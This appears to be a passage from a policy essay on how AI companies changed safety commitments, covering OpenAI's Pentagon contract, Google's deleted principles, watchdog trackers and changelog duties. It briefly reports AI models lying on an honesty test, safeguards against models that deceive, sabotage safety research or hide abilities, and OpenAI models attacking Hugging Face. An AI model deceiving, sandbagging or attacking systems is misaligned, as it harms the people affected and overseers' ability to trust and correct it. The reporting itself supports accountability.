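On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles with three broad ones, about innovation, responsibility and collaboration, and removed the list. It announced the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. The post did not mention the list. When journalists asked about the deletion, Google referred them to the post.

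Google still promised to act consistently with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh benefits against risks. But it no longer ruled out weapons, and it dropped the specific limit on surveillance.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) described the change accurately, using screenshots of the old page. A news agency report in Fortune (2025) slightly overstated the original promise, summarising it as "vows not to use the technology for weapons or surveillance". Google had ruled out surveillance only if it broke international norms.

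In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its word. In 2018 Google had called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but it had also said it was willing to adapt its approach. Still, someone who read the list in 2018 could hardly have foreseen that Google would adapt by deleting it.

### What OpenAI published about its Pentagon deal

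In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend the 2025 contracts to its classified networks. Anthropic, which had rewritten its safety framework that week, refused to sign unless the contract banned domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. On 27 February OpenAI signed instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company's principles included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force", and that the agreement contained them.

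The next day OpenAI published three red lines and two paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI added two more sentences on 2 March. The red lines are broader than the contract wording.

| Subject | Red line | Contract wording published 28 February | Wording added 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
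| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |
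| High-stakes automated decisions | No use | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | None |

The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Critics inferred that the limits might add little to existing law. According to the AI Incident Database, some also thought that Altman's phrase "human responsibility" would permit an autonomous weapon as long as a person was responsible for it. The contract excerpt supports their worry, because it requires human control only where another rule already requires it.

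OpenAI replied that it would run the models only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also kept control of its safety filters and would have staff with security clearances "in the loop". These are practical obstacles to a drone that flies and fires by itself, but they would do less to stop officers from using a model in a data centre to help choose targets. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March that the US military had used Anthropic's model for "target identification" in Iran.

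OpenAI also said the contract referred to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to them could not loosen it. In the published paragraphs, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date that identifies a particular version. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and the other statutes are part of their names, and a government lawyer could argue that the contract refers to those laws as amended.

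Critics found a more specific gap in the contract's surveillance terms. The contract protected "private information", but US agencies can buy Americans' location records and browsing histories from data brokers. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were concerned that advanced AI can combine this scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the original wording would have left purchased data "up for grabs".

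OpenAI made things worse when its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, wrongly told someone on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified government report from 2022 that describes the Pentagon and other agencies doing this. The critics had read the published text correctly.

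### The wording added on 2 March

Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, and published the result on the evening of Monday 2 March. The first new sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially bought personal data.

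Altman also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The two new sentences do not include that assurance. Altman said serving those agencies would require a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while OpenAI wrote on its website that it would require a new agreement.

Altman admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance with AI. But a Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

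Some headlines overstated what the new language guarantees. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* treated the amendment's purpose as its effect and left out the word "intentionally". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) was less likely to mislead. Sources told Axios that both sides had agreed on the language but had not yet formally signed it.

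The lawyers and former officials who spoke to The Intercept mostly doubted that the amendment would restrain the government. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the Pentagon might not regard building dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance", and called the wording "no guardrail". He also doubted that the exclusion of the NSA was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but a former Pentagon official with experience of military AI had a similar objection, calling the limit to "intentional" surveillance a "get out of jail free card".

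Their objection has a historical basis. US agencies have long argued that they may lawfully collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, a practice known as incidental collection. A ban on deliberate surveillance might not cover incidental collection.

Even so, the second sentence appears to add a limit. Buying data from brokers is generally legal, so the mention of purchased data would have no purpose if "consistent with applicable laws" allowed everything lawful. A court might therefore read the sentence as going beyond existing law, though a dispute over a classified contract may never reach a court. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. According to CNBC, Altman told staff that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have the final say over how the military used the technology.

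Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought that either OpenAI knew its red lines were empty or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract", he said. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms but then told a critic that she was not obliged to share them.

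### How many users left

The best figures on users come from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the previous day. One-star reviews rose 775% that day. Over the four days to 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

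These are estimated percentage changes, and Lee does not say how many people deleted the app, so even a large rise in deletions could involve only a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the normal weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the data end a day after the amendment, too early to show whether people came back.

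OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT had "mobilized over 1.5 million people" by 1 March. This figure is poor evidence of lost customers because the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and it doesn't specify whether those people had cancelled a subscription, signed a pledge or only shared a post.

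Staff also objected. Townhall reports that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute, and The Decoder describes OpenAI employees publicly questioning the deal. OpenAI probably cared more about whether its user numbers were rising or falling, and about its researchers' mood, than about the exact number of deletions, which it could measure itself.

### What the contract files showed in September

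According to Poulson, agreements like this contract are exempt from the government's main public spending database. The Intercept therefore sued for records about the contract under the Freedom of Information Act, obtained more than 400 pages, and published its findings on 8 September. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

One document described special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted this version of the contract. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the final text, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had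 rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and the Pentagon denied that the phrase appeared in any active contract.

The headline is accurate on either account, because nobody disputes that OpenAI was asked. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI agreed. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is true, the company resisted pressure to weaken its models and would benefit from proving it. But the government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the contract signed on 27 February.

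The government also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The files on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the absence proves little. Because OpenAI's contract predates the additions of 2 March, it can't show whether the Pentagon signed them in the form OpenAI published.

In September, OpenAI maintained that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines, without the qualifications in the paragraphs it had published. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had released the full text. By then, a federal judge had overturned the government's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", which Hegseth had imposed after the talks failed.

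### Why OpenAI gave way and Google did not

OpenAI had publicly claimed that its contract enforced its red lines, and critics could check that claim against the paragraphs it had published. Secrecy usually protects a company, but here it made OpenAI's defence harder because the company couldn't cite the rest of the contract. Short of publishing the whole contract, its easiest response was new wording. Google had made no comparable claim in 2025. It had argued openly for national security work, so critics who disagreed with it had no contradiction to point to.

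Users also had an easier way to protest in 2026. They could delete ChatGPT in seconds and install Claude, whose maker had just refused the same customer. Google's edit didn't mention a customer and made no visible change to its products, and users would have had to give up much more than a chatbot to leave Google.

How much each party had to give up probably mattered most. The Pentagon maintained that it had no intention of spying on Americans, so it could accept the new sentences without losing anything it admitted to wanting. OpenAI kept the contract, and the clause on autonomous weapons did not change. If the original text already excluded purchased data, the amendment only clarified it, but Brown's admission suggests that OpenAI gained a new limit. To restore its old list, Google would have had to give up a line of business it had just decided to enter.

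Google's staff did protest once the company used its new freedom. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google agreed a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and that on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with such agreements. Employees had urged Google in a letter to "reject any classified workloads". Turner (2026) says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had drafted red lines with advice from experts in military and surveillance law, but that Google signed without evaluating them. Turner considers Google's restrictions "even weaker than OpenAI's".

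According to Turner, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he had co-written the post that announced the 2025 revision. He may have meant the values behind the principles, but the statement is wrong as a description of the document. Anyone can check it against Google's *AI Principles*, the company's own copy of the old list.

Several people resigned, though there is no reliable total. A Google director left in June, and the title of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, quotes the complaint. Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior AI scientists, had also left by August, but Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had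 worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently left or were about to.

In 2018, a staff protest was enough to end Google's part in Project Maven. By 2026, Google had competitors ready to take the work, and it had seen the government try to blacklist Anthropic for refusing. Liguori told Bloomberg that Google had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

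## Watchdogs that read the documents

The Intercept reported within two days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use, but Zoom's new wording on AI went largely unnoticed for four months. Watchdogs try to make such discoveries depend less on luck. These independent groups monitor companies' documents and conduct, and publish what they find. Some run software that compares versions of a page. Others grade companies or check whether they have done what their own safety frameworks require.

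### From a saved page to a published finding

The method is older than today's AI labs. In 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, launched TOSBack, which tracked 44 website policies and highlighted every change. In *TOSBack*, Willison called it a "fantastic idea".

Current trackers work in much the same way. Software saves a copy of a page, compares it with the previous copy and marks the sentences that differ. Judging whether a difference matters is harder. Some trackers automate that too, including the free service ToS Watch, as its builder explains (eric-mc2, in *Terms of Service Tracker*).

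ConductAtlas, a commercial tracker, lets anyone read its archive and sells alerts. In one case, it saved OpenAI's Safety Standards page on 19 August 2026 and again on 5 September. It gave each copy a timestamp and a hash, a string of characters computed from the content, which makes later tampering easier to detect. Its software counted 14 sentences in each version and found that one had changed. That "sentence" was a long list of links, many of them to system cards. A "Load more" button had replaced the last four links, which led to documents about older models such as o3 and GPT-4o.

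ConductAtlas (2026) sensibly rated the edit low in severity, but its description of the edit as the "removal of several linked system cards and technical reports" was misleading. Presumably anyone could still find the four documents by clicking the button, which the software had not done. Someone who posted that OpenAI had removed safety reports from its website could have cited an official-looking record with hashes.

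Software can also underrate a change. On 24 May, ConductAtlas (2026) found no material difference when OpenAI condensed the same page's account of its testing, outside experts and feedback. On 2 June OpenAI deleted three sentences about testing and feedback, and ConductAtlas (2026) again rated the edit low. Both judgements are defensible if each version is compared only with the one before. But a company could remove much of what it promised through small edits, none of which a tracker rates as serious. Catching this requires comparing the newest copy with a much older one.

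Open Terms Archive, a public project that began in the French foreign ministry, asks contributors to specify which part of a web page contains the document, which reduces noise from the rest of the page. It publishes successive versions of each document and mostly leaves others to interpret them.

ConductAtlas lists 59 AI platforms but marks five, including Google DeepMind, as "monitoring pending". A subscriber who hears nothing about Google DeepMind's documents therefore can't assume they are unchanged.

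### What the trackers measure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston, checked in February 2025 whether they had done so. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly kept every part of the promise. It also graded the companies in its Seoul Tracker and criticised even the better frameworks for vague thresholds.

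METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what companies' safety frameworks have in common but does not grade them. METR first published it in August 2024, and the December 2025 version also refers to European and Californian guidance. By then, twenty companies had made the Seoul promise, and METR counted twelve with a published framework. A framework can be very weak and still be counted. xAI's allowed the release of a model as long as it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own.

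Two indices give broader scores. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies on safety for its AI Safety Index. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models.

| Tracker | Edition | What it grades | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker | February 2025 | Whether companies kept the Seoul promise, and how well | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
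| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Companies' overall approach to safety | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failing grades |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | Disclosure about models | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, so it doesn't show that every company became more secretive. A company can also score well by disclosing a great deal about a dangerous model.

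Readers can easily misread the safety grades as well. In July 2026 the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, so a reader who saw only the ranking might think it had strengthened its promises. The previous edition had given Meta, DeepSeek and xAI some of the worst grades (Kulp, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025).

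AI Watchman, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. The team found evidence that it could detect unannounced policy changes. This method avoids the main weakness of document trackers, which can't detect unwritten rules. But a model may also start refusing questions as a side effect of training, without any policy change. Counting refusals would also probably have missed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, because the model still answered the affected requests, only less well.

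The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes to safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Several of its findings come from comparing a company's published rule with its published test results, which requires no inside access. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example. In August 2025, xAI published its rule about lying, and a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9% for dishonesty. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of an AI is arguably more dangerous when the AI acts on its own, as coding models often do.

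In a second case, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode on 12 February 2026. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had done additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. That is plausible, but it is an inference from timing and test scores.

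Watchtower also noticed that in December 2025 Anthropic had published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. On its website, Anthropic calls the new document its compliance framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy". Anyone who wants to know which of Anthropic's promises a state could enforce therefore has to read the lesser-known Frontier Compliance Framework.

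Gallagher's article contains two errors of its own. It says Anthropic abandoned "binding commitments", although it later calls the same policy voluntary. It also gives another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", which must be a dishonesty rate, since xAI's limit is on lying. Both errors are small, but other people rely on watchdogs to get these details right.

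### The claim that OpenAI broke California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was treating it as High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework as a precaution. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The safeguards OpenAI listed, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, seem designed mostly to stop people from misusing the model.

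The Midas Project claimed that the framework also required safeguards in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. California's SB 53, a law in force since January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and breaking one could lead to a fine.

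The argument was about when the framework required extra safeguards. In the introduction to the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the launch as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". But according to Gallagher, it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI explained in the card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

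OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the system card had clarified it. It based its judgement about autonomy on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

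Critics rejected this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, Gallagher reports. The Midas Project said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

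The critics seem to have the better reading of the framework. Nearly a year earlier, before anyone had a stake in this dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's condition makes some practical sense because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause trouble. But the company announced the condition and relied on it in the same document. If it had amended the framework first, there might have been no case. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

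Nobody with the power to decide whether OpenAI broke the law appears to have done so publicly. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In a later article, Gallagher mentions no penalty and complains that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships. The Midas Project can't examine OpenAI's internal tests, so it can challenge the company's reading of the rule more easily than the company's claim about what the model could do.

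Fortune changed its story the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher, explaining the purpose of the system card's statement, and rewriting the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. The new headline is fairer, but it puts the denial before the claim, and someone who reads only the headline won't learn which safeguards were missing.

The Midas Project and Encode made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin thought one of the models, which OpenAI was using internally, looked "awfully like" a system at the Critical level, and that Johnston agreed, based on "a plain reading". On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for its Astra model and slowed the model's development. The watchdogs had asked a good question, but the order of events doesn't show that they caused the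 decision, because OpenAI was also dealing with the attack.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Watchdogs have their own interests, and it is fair to ask who funds them. A company that sells alerts, such as ConductAtlas, benefits when customers believe that policies change often and dangerously. Nonprofits depend on donors, who may have strong views about AI or a stake in a competing lab. OpenAI cited donors' possible stakes in competitors as a reason for demanding documents from its critics in 2025.

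Relations were already bad. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published a long report on OpenAI's leadership and its plan to restructure. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) called OpenAI "an unaccountable Big Tech giant". Meanwhile, Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, was fighting OpenAI in court. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that, as part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

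*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode supported. According to the account Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill to tell the whole story because he didn't want to distract from it.

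Johnston says the Midas Project's subpoena was nearly identical. In an interview that Futurism quotes, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which former OpenAI employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had talked to, and what it had told them. The nonprofits called the subpoenas far too broad and saw them as intimidation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder reports that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard and that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it would fit with other standards. Fortune (2026) later wrote that the company had lobbied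 against the legislation, in a report that OpenAI now wanted California's law to go further.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding organisations that had become involved in his lawsuit. That reason explains asking for financial records much better than asking for everything Calvin had written about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, the breadth of the demands could do lasting harm to watchdogs. The Midas Project needs to talk to former employees because it can't learn from documents alone how a company applies its rules. Former employees may not talk if they expect OpenAI's lawyers to read the conversation.

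The Midas Project continued to speak out after the subpoenas, and a few months later it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The subpoenas also brought these groups much more press attention than a tracker usually gets. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists them among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about OpenAI's foundation, so they may have deterred smaller groups with less money for lawyers.

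### What a finding can change

The clearest case of a company responding to a tracker dates from March 2025, when the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted a set of commitments from its transparency website. Anthropic and other companies had made these commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. They included security testing, research on bias, and sharing information about AI risks. President Trump had taken office in January, so people could reasonably suspect a political motive.

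The Midas Project found that text was missing from a page, but most people learned of this through press coverage that changed the finding. The headline of People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) focused on one subject among several, although the article's first paragraph includes Anthropic's denial. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to the Midas Project that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments. The article paraphrases Clark as saying that the deletion was unintentional, which goes further than the words it quotes.

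Anthropic promised to add a section to its website to prevent further confusion, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a retelling of TechCrunch's report. It seems to have restored the commitments, which are fourth on a list in both the version that Anthropic (2024) dated 19 November 2024 and Anthropic's copy from late August 2025. A tracker's finding therefore probably led Anthropic to make the commitments public again. There is no evidence that the finding changed what Anthropic did, because the company maintained that it had never stopped keeping the commitments, even though it had deleted them from the page.

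Anthropic's page now links to an archived copy for each half-year since January 2025. These copies are useful, but one per half-year could miss a deletion that the company reversed within weeks. The copies may be unrelated to the Midas Project's complaint.

Comparing older and newer versions of the page also shows a more important change than the one that made the news. In November 2024, Anthropic wrote there that by default it did not train its models on anything users typed or received. In July 2026, it wrote that customers could opt out of training, which means they must find a setting to get the protection they previously had by default.

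The evidence from other companies is weaker. In May 2025 the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, and TechCrunch reported it, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* notes. xAI published a fuller version in August. Public embarrassment may have sped up its release, but xAI had already promised the document, and AI Lab Watch called the resulting framework dreadful. A tracker that checks only whether a document exists gives a company credit for publishing almost anything.

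Findings can also reach officials without news coverage. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites the Seoul Tracker. This kind of influence is slower and harder to trace than a headline, but an official who reads the tracker's comparison directly doesn't depend on a reporter's summary.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy comes closest to a change in how a company operates. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed the policy and discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI then gave its compliance team a central role in handling reports, which partly addressed AIWI's concern about the influence of the company's lawyers. It also made AI safety a separate category of complaint. AIWI considers these major improvements, but also reports that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy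 when it received the criticisms. Executives may accept advice more easily in private because they don't have to concede anything publicly, but private talks also make it harder for outsiders to establish whether the advice led to the changes.

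## Changelogs and the legal duty to explain changes

Watchdogs spend much of their effort working out what a company changed, which the company already knows. The company could publish a record of its changes itself, and rules in California and the EU now call for part of that record. US states have also begun to sue over OpenAI's public statements about safety, so a company can lose money over a published statement even if it never edits it.

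### What a reader needs

To check a report that a company has changed its rules, a reader needs five things:

- the old version, because nobody can tell from the new text alone what is new
- a version number and date, which would expose most false alarms based on old screenshots
- a redline, so that a deletion on page 14 is as easy to find as a new clause on page 1
- a reason, which people can test against what the company does later
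- notice before the change takes effect, while objecting can still make a difference.

Meta's critics had the last of these in October 2026, when they found the crawling terms about two weeks before the start date.

Companies often publish a changelog without a redline. Software can produce a redline mechanically, but somebody at the company decides what goes into a changelog. OpenAI's one-sentence changelog entry of October 2025 did not stop the rumour about medical advice. Even a conscientious company can leave changes out. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.1 in April 2026, its website described two changes to the text, apart from small edits for style and clarity. The changelog inside the policy lists a third, about how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and readers could have found all three in the redline.

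A full record also lets outsiders check a company's conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic logged a new rule that a Risk Report may describe the company's models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It explained that it wanted thorough reports without having to add very recent developments at short notice. The next report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. A reader who knew the rule could see that Anthropic had used the full 30 days and that the report might leave out anything that happened after 15 July.

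### What five companies promise

The table compares safety frameworks on these five points. The entries for Anthropic come from its website and version 3.4 of its policy. The others come from the clauses on updating that METR collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. Those entries show what the companies had promised, and a company may do more than it promised.

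| Company | Old versions | Version number | Redline | Reasons | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All on its website, though it promises to keep only the current one there | Yes, with a date | For five of eight revisions | Often given, though it promises only to record the differences | New text public by the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI | No promise | Version 2 | No promise | No promise | No promise |
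| Google DeepMind | No promise | Version 3.0 | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Meta | No promise | Described as the "first iteration" | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| xAI | No promise | None in METR's list | No promise | No promise | Intends to publish updates, but gives no date |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do describe internal procedures for changing their frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies review the new version along with an assessment of how well the company has followed the old one. Neither procedure covers what the public will learn about the change. Both companies also promised to revisit their frameworks at least once a year, but OpenAI promised only to "review and potentially update" its own. It could have kept that promise in 2026 without changing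 the framework or telling anyone about the review.

Anthropic has the best record of the five, but it has loosened its rule on notice. Version 2.2 of its policy promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may first see a change on the day it takes effect. This loosening does not appear in any changelog entry since version 2.2. The practical loss is small, since the old wording would have allowed publication the evening before, but a company that gives no real notice learns of objections to a change only after making it.

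### A rewrite without a redline

Anthropic's update page has redlines for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers can therefore see every altered word in those smaller revisions, but must compare the documents themselves for the two largest. In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the escape clause from its commitment to pause, and in version 3.0 it removed the commitment. The missing redline for version 2.1 is the hardest to excuse, because Anthropic called that update minor. A redline would have been easy to read and would have shown the promise Anthropic dropped.

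A redline would have helped much less for version 3.0. Redlining software looks for matching strings of words, so when a company reorganises a document and rewrites most of its sentences, the software marks nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as inserted. The result is accurate, but a reader learns little more from it than from reading the two versions side by side.

A redline can also hide a change in how binding a rule is. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved protection against theft by foreign states into a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Similar words about security appear in both documents, so a reader who searches for them might think the requirement still applied. The difference is in the column heading and an introductory sentence, where Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

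A table listing every promise in version 2.2 would have been more useful. Each entry would show whether Anthropic had kept the promise, weakened it, turned it into a recommendation or dropped it, along with its new location and the reason. Lawyers have long made such tables when consolidating several statutes into one, so that readers can trace where each section went. Anthropic's table might have run to two or three pages, and the company would have had to write "dropped", or something close to it, beside the commitment to pause.

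Anthropic instead published a two-sentence changelog entry, and one of those sentences just links to the announcement. The announcement does give reasons, but the changelog is the part of the policy that is supposed to record the differences, and for the most important revision it contains only a link.

### Duties in California, the EU and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

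This is a real duty to explain, but it leaves out much of what a reader needs. The company doesn't have to mark the changes or keep the old version online, and it makes the initial decision about whether a modification is material. It may also publish its justification a month after the change, when the public argument will usually be over.

It may also be unclear which document the duty covers. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but that it will address the rest in separate documents. In a footnote that mentions SB 53, it explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it. If the legal duty applies only to Anthropic's compliance framework, the company could rewrite the better-known policy without owing California a justification. Anthropic still gave its reasons for dropping the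 commitment to pause, but another company might not explain a similar change.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. Under Measure 1.3, they must accompany every update of their framework, even an immaterial one, with a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or that they aren't following it.

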